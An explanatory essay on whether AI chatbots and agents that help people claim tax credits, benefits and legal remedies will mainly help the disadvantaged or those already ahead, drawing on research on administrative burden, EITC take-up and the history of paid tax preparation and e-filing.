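# Who gains first when AI agents help people navigate legal and financial systems

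## How people get help with taxes, benefits and courts

Navigation assistance is help with finding out what the rules allow and completing the steps to claim, file, dispute or pay. It can come from a person, a program or an AI system. People need it because many rights and government payments have to be claimed, and someone who never asks usually gets nothing, even with a strong case. A worker has to claim a tax credit on a tax return, a patient has to dispute a hospital bill that looks wrong, and a tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit may have to sue.

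Whether people claim a benefit depends a good deal on how much work it takes to claim it. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, gathered estimates of take-up, the share of people entitled to a benefit who receive it. Take-up was close to 100% for Social Security and Medicare, the US pension and health insurance programs that mainly serve older people. It was about two-thirds for food stamps and between 30% and 60% for unemployment insurance. These figures are old, but the explanation still applies. A program meant only for some people has to identify who is eligible, and it does so with forms and demands for proof.

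### What claiming costs

Administrative burden is the learning, paperwork and stress involved in dealing with an institution. Moynihan and colleagues, writing about government, divide it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. A bank or a hospital billing office can impose the same burden.

Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a program exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. A separated father faces them when he tries to work out whether his daughter counts as his "qualifying child" for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a US payment to low- and middle-income workers. Compliance costs are the effort of doing what the rules require, such as finding school letters that show she lived with him for more than half the year. Psychological costs are stigma, stress and loss of control. To avoid the stigma, a woman might go without food stamps because she does not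 want her neighbors to see her use them.

Many eligible people miss out on benefits simply because they don't know enough about them. In surveys that Moynihan and colleagues cite, 43% of people eligible for the earned income tax credit (EITC) did not know about it, and 33% wrongly believed that they did not qualify. Reminders from the tax agency raised take-up by 41% among people who had at first failed to claim. In an experiment, helping families with the application for college financial aid sharply increased both applications and enrollment.

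Some of the burden has a purpose, since the proof that the father must find also stops a parent whose child lives elsewhere from collecting the money. But Moynihan and colleagues argue that the level of burden and how the state and the citizen share it are often deliberate political choices. Their main case is Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, in Wisconsin, where the burden on applicants changed under three governors in line with each one's politics.

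### Four ways to file a US tax return

Most people in the United States must file an income tax return. The Tax Policy Center's *Voluntary, But Not Optional* explains that individuals calculate and report their own income. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, checks the returns afterwards.

Filing a tax return takes an average of 11 hours and 27 minutes, according to the Department of the Treasury's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), and the country's 170 million filers together spend about $49.8 billion a year out of pocket. Filers without business income spend 8 hours and $160, while those with it spend 21 hours and $610, according to IRS figures in the National Taxpayers Union's *Individual income tax compliance burdens ease for the new filing season*. The Treasury counts only time and money, so its totals exclude psychological costs such as the dread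 of an audit.

For many low-income workers, the largest benefit of filing a tax return is the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). They must file and claim it to receive it, even if they owe no tax. According to the IRS (2026), 23.5 million workers and families received about $68.5 billion for tax year 2024, an average of $2,916 each, while about one in five eligible people did not claim the credit. The rules are a large part of what makes claiming it difficult. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026), an independent office within the IRS, lists four tests for a qualifying child, covering relationship, age, residency and filing status. These differ from the tests for the Child Tax Credit, which many of the same parents also claim.

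People can file a tax return on their own, on paper or with software, pay a preparer, or go to a free volunteer site. The IRS's *2026 Filing season statistics* (2026) show 143.7 million returns received by May 1, 2026. Taxpayers filed 65.6 million of these electronically themselves, which requires software, and tax professionals filed 74.7 million electronically. Only about 3.4 million returns came in any other way, so few people now file on paper.

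A paid preparer is anyone who takes money to complete another person's tax return. *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that over 85 million taxpayers, or 57%, used one in fiscal year 2024. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) goes to low- and moderate-income workers, and GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2006) estimated that two-thirds of those who claimed it for tax year 2002 paid someone to prepare their return, a higher share than among taxpayers generally.

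Paid tax preparers differ in their qualifications and in what they can do for clients. Lawyers and certified public accountants hold state licenses, and enrolled agents must generally pass a three-part IRS examination. GAO counted about 296,000 preparers with one of these or a related credential in December 2025, and some 575,000 without one. In most states, non-credentialed preparers need no particular education or experience, only an IRS identification number. The difference matters most when the IRS questions a return. According to the IRS's *Understanding tax return preparer credentials and qualifications*, a credentialed preparer can represent the client through audit, appeal and collection. A non-credentialed preparer can represent a client only after joining a voluntary training program, and then only in limited dealings over returns he or she prepared. Some paid preparers, known as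 "ghost preparers", leave their identification number off the return.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service warns that taxpayers remain responsible for an inaccurate return even if someone else prepared it. GAO has found many mistakes in returns done by preparers.

Volunteer Income Tax Assistance and Tax Counseling for the Elderly offer free tax preparation by trained volunteers to people who meet certain criteria. *Volunteers needed to provide no-cost tax services for the upcoming filing season* (IRS, 2025) lists EITC-eligible families, people with disabilities, people with limited English and seniors among those served. In 2026, volunteers filed over 2.8 million returns at more than 9,000 sites (IRS, 2026), about 2% of the national total.

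### Helpers in law and benefits

People dealing with courts or benefit offices can get help from lawyers and legal aid organizations. Lawyers can advise, draft documents and argue in court, but they often charge more than a small claim is worth. Legal aid organizations help people with low incomes for free, as far as their budgets allow. In most US civil cases, including debt and eviction, the court does not appoint a lawyer for someone who cannot afford one. Many people therefore represent themselves and are known as self-represented or pro se litigants.

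A caseworker at the benefits agency often explains the rules to applicants. The same caseworker may also judge whether they qualify, so an applicant who is unsure how to describe her living arrangements may not want to talk it through with the caseworker.

Claims companies handle the paperwork in return for a share of the money. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, cite compensation for delayed flights and personal injury claims in the UK, where such companies have long submitted template claims in bulk. Some companies now advertise AI for similar work. A business that is paid a percentage will naturally look for similar claims that pay well, which leaves out many people with small or unusual problems.

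### What AI adds at each step

An AI agent is a language-model system that can use tools and take steps for a user, while a text-only chatbot drafts text and leaves those steps to the user. Schmitz and colleagues matched each kind of administrative burden to an AI capability that might reduce it. The right-hand column below follows their list, and the column beside it shows what a text-only chatbot does.

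| Step | Chatbot that only drafts text | Agent acting for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering a benefit | Answers if the user thinks to ask | Looks for entitlements regularly and alerts the user |
| Explaining a rule | Puts it in plain language | Also checks the user's own records against it |
| Drafting | Writes a letter, appeal or complaint for the user to send | Writes it with the whole case history at hand |
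| Filling in a form | Says what belongs in each box | Works through the website |
| Gathering documents | Lists what the user needs | Finds the files and attaches them |
| Watching a deadline | Explains when a reply is due | Tracks the date and can send the reply |
| Submitting and following up | Leaves this to the user | Submits, checks progress and deals with rejections |

Most of the use officials have noticed so far fits the middle column. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 recent surges in demand for government services that officials or other credible sources had attributed to AI. In 87% of them, language models were cheaply producing legally sophisticated text, and people did the rest by hand. The researchers found no clear sign of agents using government websites on their own, but their method would tend to miss such agents. Officials can recognize a chatbot's prose in a long letter,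 while a form filled in by an agent may look exactly like one filled in by a person.

Consumer tax tools stop at a similar point. In April 2026, a help page from TurboTax, Intuit's tax software, listed what users could do with it inside ChatGPT: estimate a refund, compare filing options, upload documents against a personal checklist and book a human expert. The list did not include a tool for submitting a return.

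Agents can already do much more of the preparation. *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee* (Gaetano, 2026) describes one that handles nearly all the work on a Form 1040, the standard individual return, including parts that depend on context. Submission raises obstacles that have little to do with tax law, such as the complicated logins and in-person appointments that Schmitz and colleagues mention. The studies they cite on agents' trouble with websites date from 2023 and 2024, so logins may be less of an obstacle by now, but better models will not remove the need to attend appointments in person.

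*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) sets two requirements for a tax assistant besides accuracy: it should recognize when it is too uncertain to advise, and it should show its reasoning so that a taxpayer or an auditor can check each answer. People who use an AI tool need these safeguards at least as much as a preparer's clients do, since they too are responsible for their returns.

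### When a person decides to file

Economists have a simple model of who claims and who does not. A person files when

chance of success × value of the claim > cost of filing

where the cost includes fees, hours and stress, all put into dollars. Take an invented claim worth $800 with a 70% chance of success. On average it brings in 0.7 × $800 = $560. If filing costs $600, perhaps because it takes a lawyer's letter and a day off work, the person does better to leave it alone. If an AI tool cuts the cost to $150, filing yields an expected $410 after costs, and the claim goes in.

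That person is a new entrant, someone who files only because help became cheap. Suppose a neighbor has the same claim and knows an adviser who will handle it for $300. She would have filed anyway, with an expected gain of $260 after costs. If she uses the AI tool instead, she is a switcher and saves $150. Her saving is income that the adviser loses. The new entrant's gain comes from whoever has to pay the claim, whose expected payout rises by $560. A count of people using AI tools does not distinguish new entrants from switchers.

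*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* describes a taxpayer who might choose between an inexpensive AI preparer and a costlier human one. Most people with income have to file, so much of the use of AI in tax filing would probably be like this, with people switching from one kind of help to another. The new filers would mainly be people who need not file but could claim a credit such as the EITC. AI has more room to bring in new people in lawsuits and billing disputes, because nobody has to start one.

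AI can also change the model's other terms, raising the chance of success by finding a missing document or the value of a claim by spotting a larger credit. But bad advice can leave people worse off. Suppose the true chance of success in the example is 30% and a rejected claim brings a $200 penalty. The claim is then worth 0.3 × $800 − 0.7 × $200 = $100, which is less than the $150 it costs to file. A person whom a chatbot has convinced that the chance is 70% will still file, and lose $50 on average.

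People do not actually make this calculation. Moynihan and colleagues point to research showing that people put off a nuisance today even when doing so means losing a large benefit later, so a burden that looks minor to an administrator can have dramatic effects. Schmitz and colleagues accept that individuals behave this way but argue that the model often describes whole populations well. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, for instance, reports rose by 33%. They write that people in Germany's social courts now contest refusals more often when a lot of money is at stake because doing so has become easy, and that there is no evidence that their chances of winning have improved.

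## What it means to gain first

A person can be first to gain from AI in four senses: they can be first to have access to help, to use it, to get good help, or to have a net gain. Net gain is what the user receives because of the help, minus fees, time, and any later repayment or penalty. People easily confuse the four because a person must have access to a tool to use it, and must use it to profit from it. But a group can lead on one measure and trail on another.

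### Access, use, quality and net gain

Free File, a partnership between the IRS and tax software companies, lets people below an income limit file a federal return for free. Richer people don't have this option, but most people who do have it don't use it. Renter (2026), in *Millions of Eligible Filers Didn't Use IRS Free File*, reports that 70% of filers qualify but only 2% of returns go through it. GAO found in 2022 that the vast majority of eligible taxpayers used other methods, which they may have paid for. Direct File, the IRS's own free tool, also went mostly unused before the agency suspended it. According to TIGTA (2026), the Treasury's inspector general for tax, about 32 million people were eligible in 2025, 751,000 registered, and 59% of those who registered did not file with it.

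People can also use AI to the same extent but get help of different quality. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. In two of the four versions of the market, the experiment randomly assigned each person's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The same item sold for $3.64 more on average with Opus, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Yet participants rated the deals as equally fair. They were volunteers from one company, and the sums were small. But a taxpayer would have even less chance of noticing a weak tool, because a seller can at least see the price of the bicycle, while a credit that the software overlooks doesn't appear on the return.

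Good quality does not guarantee a gain either. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. A control group, who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew, did better than the people with AI. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a mother asking a chatbot whether she can claim a tax credit for her son might similarly fail to mention that he has lived with his grandmother since March.

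A refund usually arrives well before any letter questioning it, so a count of refunds in the spring would include people who will end up worse off.

### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) divides inequality in AI agents into availability, quality and quantity. Availability is whether a person can use even one agent. The authors point out that a working agent needs a good deal of software around the language model, so someone with a free chatbot may still have no agent. Quality covers the agent's intelligence, speed and reliability, the tools it can use, and its disposition, since an aggressive manner may help in a negotiation but do harm elsewhere. Quantity is how many agents a person or company can run at once.

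The number of agents each party has is the most useful addition to the four senses above. A landlord with 200 apartments could set agents to pursue every late payment, while each tenant has one agent and one dispute. The tools an agent can use also matter. An agent that can log in to a benefits website can finish a claim there, but an equally intelligent agent that the website blocks can only explain how. Sharp and colleagues therefore see the owners of websites and software platforms as gatekeepers who can raise or lower the quality of other people's agents.

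Sharp and colleagues' division is weaker on what people do with an agent once one is available to them. It counts deliberate refusal as a gap in availability, which groups people who distrust AI with people who cannot afford it, though a subsidy would help only the second group. Sharp and colleagues do recognize that two people with identical agents may get different results because of their equipment or digital skills, so inequality could persist even if everyone had the same agent. That is a good reason to measure use and net gain separately.

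### Gains compared with other people, and gains to sellers

A person gains in absolute terms if she is better off than before, and in relative terms if she moves up compared with others. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of gain in a randomized trial with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Each participant had to diagnose a business problem from several documents and write a reply to the boss, with or without an AI assistant. Both the more and the less educated groups did better with AI, but the less educated improved more. The gap between them shrank by about three quarters, from 0.548 standard deviations to 0.139.

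A family's tax refund does not shrink when the neighbors' refund grows, so the absolute gain is what matters for a tax credit, but in a negotiation one side's gain is the other's loss. In Anthropic's experiment, the average price was $24.18 when Opus agents sold to Haiku agents and $18.63 when both sides used Opus. A tool that would serve a buyer well enough against a human seller may cost her money against a seller with a better tool.

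Some of the gain goes to whoever sells the help. If AI saves a person $400 in accountant's fees and the AI company charges $300, the company keeps most of the benefit. Sellers of human help may also profit, even as they lose clients. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), who work for the AI company micro1, explain how this could happen among law firms in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*. Clients move the work where price matters most to them to cheap alternatives. The remaining clients are willing to pay more, so an expensive firm can raise its prices while its share of the work falls. The largest US law firms reported 13% revenue growth in 2025 although their billable hours were nearly flat, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Zhang and colleagues note that much of the movement of work between firms began before generative AI.

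### Two households

Take two invented households. One pays an accountant $400 a year, switches to an AI tool that costs $50, and saves $350. The other has never claimed a credit worth $2,000 and now does so with a free chatbot. There is a 30% chance that the claim is wrong, in which case the household must repay the $2,000 with a 20% penalty, or $400. Its expected gain is

0.7 × $2,000 − 0.3 × $400 = $1,280

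On average, the new claimant gains far more than the household that switched from an accountant to an AI tool. But only seven in ten new claimants gain $2,000, and the other three in ten lose $400. Those who lose also have to pay the IRS $2,400, perhaps long after they spent the refund on rent. The $350 saved by switching is safer, provided that the AI tool is as good as the accountant. If the tool misses $350 in tax savings that the accountant would have found, the household gains nothing.

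The penalty in the example is based on the IRS's real one, which is 20% of the part of an underpayment due to negligence or disregard of the rules, plus interest, according to the agency's *Accuracy-related penalty*. A household that took care and made an honest mistake might owe only the repayment and interest. But the IRS can ban people from claiming certain credits for two years if it decides they disregarded the rules recklessly or intentionally. A Taxpayer Advocate Service study put the average loss at about $4,100 for each year of a ban, according to the National Society of Tax Professionals' *Taxpayers Can Lose Thousands When the IRS Doesn't Follow Its Own Procedures*. Suppose every wrong claim in the example led to a ban, and the household would have been entitled to the $2,000 in both of the next two years. A wrong claim would then cost it $4,400, and the expected gain would fall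 to $80.

The example also assumes that the IRS catches every wrong claim. If it caught only half, the household's expected gain would rise to $1,640, and other taxpayers would pay for the mistakes it missed.

### The levelling argument

The levelling argument says that cheap help is worth most to people who had none. It rests on five premises.

| Premise | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
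| Many people have good claims that they do not pursue for lack of help | Most of those who do not claim turn out to be ineligible, or are owed very little |
| AI makes help affordable for them | The versions that work well are expensive |
| They use it for those claims | Most users already filed, or already had an adviser |
| It brings their results close to those of more skilled people | In trials, less skilled people gain less than others, or lose |
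| Their gains last | Repayments, penalties and lost cases use up the money |

The Argentine trial is good evidence that AI can bring less skilled people close to the results of more skilled people. People who had used AI did no worse than those who hadn't when they later answered questions without it, so the improvement did not depend entirely on having the tool at hand. But better-educated people still wrote more detailed prompts and organized the work better, which helps explain why a gap remained.

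It is less certain whether gains last. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who represent themselves in federal court, describes a long-running disagreement between optimists, who expect cheap drafting to open the courts to more people, and skeptics. The skeptics expect a two-tier system of legal help and doubt that superficial assistance reliably leads to better outcomes. Both could be right, since people can get into court more easily and still lose.

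How much a new entrant gains depends on why she had not claimed before. Zhang and colleagues model a person who can hire a lawyer, represent herself or drop the matter. Suppose a lawyer costs $3,000 and wins 80% of the time, while she would win 50% of the time on her own, after drafting work that costs her the equivalent of $1,000. She will drop claims worth less than $2,000, represent herself in those worth between $2,000 and about $6,700, and hire the lawyer for larger ones. If AI cuts the drafting cost to $200, she will represent herself in claims worth between $400 and about $9,300. Some people with small claims will therefore bring them for the first time, and some with large claims will represent themselves instead of hiring a lawyer. The largest gain, $800, goes to people who were already representing themselves. A new entrant with a $1,000 claim gains only $300 on average.

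Someone who dropped a claim because it cost too much can gain at most the cost that AI removes. The household with the $2,000 credit gains $1,280, far more than the $400 that an accountant might have charged. A gain that large is possible only if the household did not know about the credit, wrongly thought it did not qualify, or kept putting off the paperwork. The levelling argument is therefore strongest where people do not know what they are owed, as has been true of many people eligible for the EITC. They need an agent that looks for benefits without being asked, because a chatbot only responds to questions.

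### The head-start argument

The head-start argument says that people with money, skills and larger claims adopt AI sooner and use it better, and so pull ahead. It has four premises:

1. **Advantaged people start earlier.** Anthropic (2026) found that use of Claude was heaviest in high-income countries and, within the United States, in places with more knowledge workers. The premise would matter little if others caught up before much money had changed hands. US states are converging, but at the pace Anthropic measured they would take another five to nine years to reach equal use per person. Surveys of who uses AI for taxes and benefits are a more direct test.
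2. **They use it better.** People who had used Claude for at least six months had a success rate about four percentage points higher than newer users, after Anthropic allowed for differences in task, model and country. Claude itself judged success, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it. A trial in which results did not depend on who gave the instructions would count against this premise.
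3. **They have more to claim.** This would fail to give them a larger gain if they were already pursuing their large claims with paid help, because AI would then save them only the fee. They may also be reluctant to use it where a mistake would be expensive. Zhang and colleagues build that reluctance into their model of business clients.
4. **Their lead lasts.** Evidence that beginners catch up quickly, or that simpler tools make skill unimportant, would count against it.

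The evidence on skill is mixed. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which participants studied a technical subject with or without AI. Those who were good at getting, filtering and checking AI's answers gained a lot, while those who were worst at this gained little or did worse. But neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted the gains, so the people who use AI best may not be the ones who were ahead before. Giving participants diagrams of the main concepts narrowed the spread of results, which suggests a lead in skill need not last.

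In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated for them, and outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person. Some people were much better than others at getting an agent to pursue what they wanted. But in Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic controlled for what people had initially asked for. A good model may make up for poor instructions in simple haggling, but Project Deal was a small experiment among an AI company's employees.

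Field evidence from Kenya more clearly supports the head-start side. According to *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a research review, entrepreneurs who were already doing well gained from AI advice, while the revenue and profit of weaker ones fell. The stronger entrepreneurs tended to act on advice specific to their business, while the weaker ones followed generic tips.

The Kenyan and Argentine results probably differ in large part because the tasks differed. In Argentina, the documents contained everything participants needed, and the AI could write most of the answer. In Kenya, people had to judge which suggestions suited their business and then act on them. A tax tool that asks for each fact in turn is closer to the Argentine task, so it seems more likely to narrow the gap between users. Asking a chatbot whether to sue a landlord is closer to the Kenyan task, so experience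 should matter more.

Both arguments can be true. Advantaged people may gain earliest, while someone who starts two years later gains more from a single claim.

### An agent as a basic entitlement

If agents become important for getting what people are owed, a government might treat access to an agent as a basic entitlement. Sharp and colleagues raise the idea of "universal basic agency", which would give every citizen a baseline of AI assistance, by analogy with universal basic income. They connect it to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that justice concerns the distribution of "primary goods", things such as income that are useful to people whatever their aims. An agent that can claim, file and negotiate might be another such good.

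In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) propose a right that requires less of the state. Under it, a person entitled to use an online service could ordinarily send an authenticated agent in her place, and the service would need a good reason to block it. They argue that agents could give ordinary people help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers and assistants, such as help challenging unfair charges. However, the right would not provide an agent to anyone who lacks one.

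*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the European Union's AI Act does not adequately address whether the benefits of AI agents are distributed fairly.

Sharp and colleagues acknowledge difficulties with a universal entitlement. Societies already tolerate very unequal access to lawyers and financial advisers, so supporters of an entitlement need to explain why agents are different. A government that backed a single supplier could also leave everyone dependent on it. The Free File figures suggest that people may not use what they are entitled to. And in a dispute, someone with a basic agent would still be at a disadvantage against someone with a better one. The case for an entitlement is therefore stronger for claiming benefits, where a competent agent is enough, than for disputes in which the other side can pay for a better one.

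### From tax preparation to AI

Americans have had paid preparers and tax software for decades, so the tax record can show who gained early and whether the gains lasted. The argument for using it to predict the effects of AI runs as follows:

1. Paid preparers and software reduced the work of filing and claiming for people who did not know the rules.
2. Who gained depended on who took up the help, what it cost, how often it was wrong and how the IRS responded.
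3. AI reduces the same kinds of work in taxes, benefits, bills and lawsuits.
4. Take-up, cost, errors and the response of institutions will affect the results of AI in much the same way.
5. The kinds of people who gained first from tax help are therefore likely to gain first from AI.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because AI differs from earlier tax help in several ways.

General chatbots are free or cheap, while a paid preparer charges for each return. If fees were the main barrier for poorer people, AI should reach them sooner than tax help did. But most people did not use Free File even though it was free, so removing fees may not be enough. Sharp and colleagues also expect companies to offer basic agents cheaply to almost everyone and charge more for better planning and a wider range of tools, which might shift the divide from access to quality.

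Tax software runs fixed rules, so the same entries produce the same return, and the company can correct a mistake for all its customers at once. A language model writes free text, and its answer can change with small differences in wording. Bean and colleagues describe two people who reported very similar symptoms of a brain hemorrhage. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The error record of tax software may therefore be a poor guide to how often chatbots err, and the record of human preparers, whose answers also vary, may be a better one. Because it writes free text, a language model can also help with a complaint or an appeal that no standard form covers.

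A person normally files only one federal tax return a year, however rich or determined they are, but can file many complaints, appeals and lawsuits. AI could therefore give much larger gains to a few people with a lot to dispute, who would also get more practice. The tax record has no close parallel, although a preparer with hundreds of clients can repeat the same mistake or trick on all of their returns.

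Finally, the other side may have AI too. A debt collector or an insurer can answer an AI-written letter with one of its own at almost no cost. If both sides improve equally, a customer with AI may end up no better off than before, while a customer without it faces a stronger opponent. A tax credit is different because the law sets its amount by formula, so a family with a good claim does not have to outbargain anyone to receive it.

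## Who took up tax help, and who kept the money

Low-income workers in the United States who claimed the EITC filed their taxes electronically years before most higher earners did, because it brought them a large refund sooner. Under the head-start argument, better-off people would have taken up this new kind of help first. The low-income workers usually had to pay a preparer to file electronically, though, and part of the refund went on fees and loans.

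### Who used each kind of help first

The IRS first tested electronic filing in 1985 with H&R Block, the largest tax preparation chain, and introduced it the following year. *Electronic filing, tax preparers and participation in the Earned Income Tax Credit* (Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches, 2007) traced its spread through yearly samples of federal returns. The table shows the percentages of each group that filed electronically and that used a paid preparer. Lower earners are separated from higher earners at an income of about $32,000 in 2000 prices.

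| Tax year | E-filed: EITC claimants | E-filed: lower earners | E-filed: higher earners | Preparer: EITC claimants | Preparer: lower earners | Preparer: higher earners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 43 | 41 | 57 |
| 1991 | 36 | 12 | 6 | 51 | 45 | 55 |
| 1993 | 42 | 16 | 8 | 55 | 46 | 55 |
| 1994 | 26 | 13 | 7 | 52 | 46 | 55 |
| 1996 | 36 | 20 | 10 | 57 | 47 | 56 |
| 1999 | 54 | 32 | 23 | 67 | 52 | 58 |

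EITC claimants were well ahead in e-filing by 1991, but they were slower to take the lead in paid preparation. Higher earners used preparers more in 1988, and EITC claimants moved clearly ahead only in the late 1990s. Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches suggest that people with low incomes find the forms harder, while people with high incomes have more complicated returns. Both groups still used preparers heavily for tax year 2002. According to GAO, 64% of taxpayers with incomes above $100,000 used one, about the same share as among EITC claimants. Only a third of people who filed the simplest form paid for help.

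Software that people use at home came later, and its first users were probably better off. Until the late 1990s, almost anyone who wanted to file electronically had to go through a tax business. Online filing made up only about 8% of electronic returns in 1999, and Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches think the share was lower among poorer taxpayers. E-filing by higher earners more than doubled between 1996 and 1999, as online filing became popular. The tax data do not separate online filing from filing through a professional, so this increase is at best weak evidence that better-off people used home software first.

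Software seems to have replaced pencil and paper more than it replaced preparers. About a third of taxpayers did their returns without software or a preparer in 1998, but only 4% did in 2015, according to figures from the law professor Jacob Goldin cited in a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. The share of taxpayers using a paid preparer barely changed, from 56% for tax year 2002 to 57% in fiscal year 2024. In the 2026 season up to May 8, self-prepared electronic returns grew by 1.7% over the year before and professionally prepared ones by 0.6%, according to the IRS, so any shift toward software is slow.

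There is much less evidence on age, education and language. EITC claimants with children are mostly fairly young single women. In a survey that Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches cite, 27% of low-income Hispanic parents had heard of the EITC, compared with 58% of people overall. A Spanish-speaking preparer might matter a great deal to the other 73%, but the figure does not show who used help.

### Why a quick refund mattered

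A refund anticipation loan is a short-term loan against a tax refund. The preparer arranges it, and a bank pays out the money within days and collects the refund when the IRS sends it. Electronic filing made these loans safer for lenders and quicker for customers. An IRS insider cited by Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches recalled that people could at first e-file only by paying a private preparer. Some people in the industry thought the loans were the main reason e-filing grew.

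The IRS helped lenders by telling them whether it expected to pay a refund in full or hold some back for debts. In late 1994 it announced that it would stop, and H&R Block's shares fell 17% that day. Among EITC claimants, the share filing electronically dropped from 42% for tax year 1993 to 26% for 1994. Part of the drop has an innocent explanation, because workers without children became eligible in 1994 and the number of claimants rose from 15.1 million to 19 million. But even if none of the additional claimants had filed electronically, the share would have fallen only to

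0.42 × 15.1 ÷ 19 = 33%

So at least 1.4 million fewer claimants filed electronically than the year before. This fits the idea that many of them wanted the loan more than the electronic return. The IRS also tightened its checks on EITC claims around that time, which may account for some of the drop.

The differences between states fit the same pattern. Averaged over 1988 to 1999, 63% of returns in Iowa had professional help and 9% claimed the EITC. In Mississippi, 47% had professional help and 31% claimed the EITC. About 20% of Mississippi returns were filed electronically, compared with 13% in Iowa. People hired preparers for many reasons, but e-filing spread fastest where many people expected a credit.

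### Whether help brought in new claimants

GAO found that EITC claimants who paid a preparer for tax year 2002 had a median refund more than $900 higher than those who did their own returns. This gap doesn't necessarily measure the benefit of using a preparer, because parents with several children qualify for larger credits and may be more likely to pay for help, and some of the extra money may have come from wrong claims.

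Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches found a better test in the dates when states began to accept electronic returns. A preparer could send a customer's federal and state returns electronically only once the state had a program. South Carolina introduced one in 1990, ten states did in 1992, and Vermont waited until 2001. If e-filing brings in new claimants, then EITC claims should jump in each state soon after its program starts, compared with states that have not started yet. The researchers estimated, for 42 states with programs:

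share of filers claiming = effect of the program + the state's usual level + the national change that year + the state's own trend

They focused on incomes between about $10,600 and $31,800 to exclude the childless workers who became eligible in 1994. After a state started its program, the increase in federal e-filing in this income range equaled 1.05% of all the state's filers, and the increase in EITC claims equaled 0.83%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives their main estimate, that 79% of the additional e-filers were new EITC claimants. Relative to the number of claims already made in this income range, the increase in claims was about 13%.

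Two checks make this more believable. E-filing did not change among households with incomes between about $30,000 and $100,000, who had less to gain from a quick refund. When states let people file by telephone, electronic returns rose but EITC claims did not, as expected, because nobody could claim the EITC that way.

However, the effect was clear only at incomes between about $10,000 and $20,000, where the credit is largest. Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches treat the weak results on either side as a reason for caution. People may have moved into this range by changing what they earned or reported. The effect was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only the 26 states with at least four years of data before and after the change. They counted claims, so they could not tell how many new claimants were entitled to the money.

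Most of the people who filed electronically did so through a tax business, so Linos et al.'s description of this result as an effect of tax preparation software is misleading. Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches suspect that the businesses sought out customers who would not otherwise have filed, but they could not separate that explanation from simpler ones, such as less hassle or more information about the credit. If they are right, a program that waits for people to open it might have brought in far fewer filers.

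### Filing as the main obstacle

Goldin (2018), in *Tax Benefit Complexity and Take-up*, argues that most of the EITC's complexity stops mattering once people file with software or a preparer. Informational complexity is the work of gathering the facts a claim needs, such as income and the children's ages. Computational complexity is the work of calculating the credit from those facts. The EITC has a lot of computational complexity, which software handles in seconds, but in his view little informational complexity. An eligible mother who enters her wages and her children's birth dates will get the credit even if she has never heard of it.

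So the eligible people who miss out on the credit are mainly those who do not file at all. Goldin therefore recommends that governments and charities focus on getting people to file with help, and he expects little from campaigns that only advertise the credit. He also suggests making the reward for filing more visible, for instance by giving people a personal estimate of their refund.

The claim that the facts are easy to supply is the weak point. Shaviro (2018), a tax scholar, points out that a claimant still has to establish facts such as where a child spends time when there is more than one household. The separated father described at the beginning can easily type his daughter's age into a program, but the program cannot count the nights she slept at his home. Helpers can also fail to ask for the facts they need. In *Preying Preparers*, Allen-Kyle's report for the advocacy group Color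 Of Change, a woman named Teresa says her H&R Block preparer asked only for her wage statement and driver's license. The next year, an accountant she was dating noticed that she had not claimed the EITC and amended her return.

Official figures do not show clearly how often this happens. An IRS study estimated that 13% to 18% of eligible people missed the credit for 1996 because they did not file, but it assumed that every eligible person who filed had claimed it.

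Goldin later helped test his recommendation. In *Tax Filing and Take-Up*, Goldin, Homonoff and colleagues (2021) studied an IRS experiment with low-income workers who had not filed for 2017. The agency sent 56,000 letters telling households about free tax preparation, according to SIEPR (2021), Stanford's economic policy institute. Filing rose only modestly. Of the people who filed because of the letters, 43% claimed the EITC, and their average credit was $861.

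That is good evidence that filing leads to claiming for a large minority of non-filers. It gives less support to the levelling argument, whose first premise is that many people have good claims they do not pursue. The average EITC is about $2,500 by Allen-Kyle's figure, so these new claimants were owed roughly a third of the usual amount. A letter about free help was also not enough to get most people to file. Linos et al. cite three studies of other outreach. IRS notices raised EITC claims in one, outreach raised filing by about half a percentage point in another, and notices from employers had no effect in the third.

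### Knowledge that spreads between neighbors

People can know that the EITC exists without knowing how it works. As earnings rise, the credit grows, levels off and then shrinks. In interviews with 42 families, 90% had heard of it, but only two families knew they had to earn a certain amount to get the largest credit.

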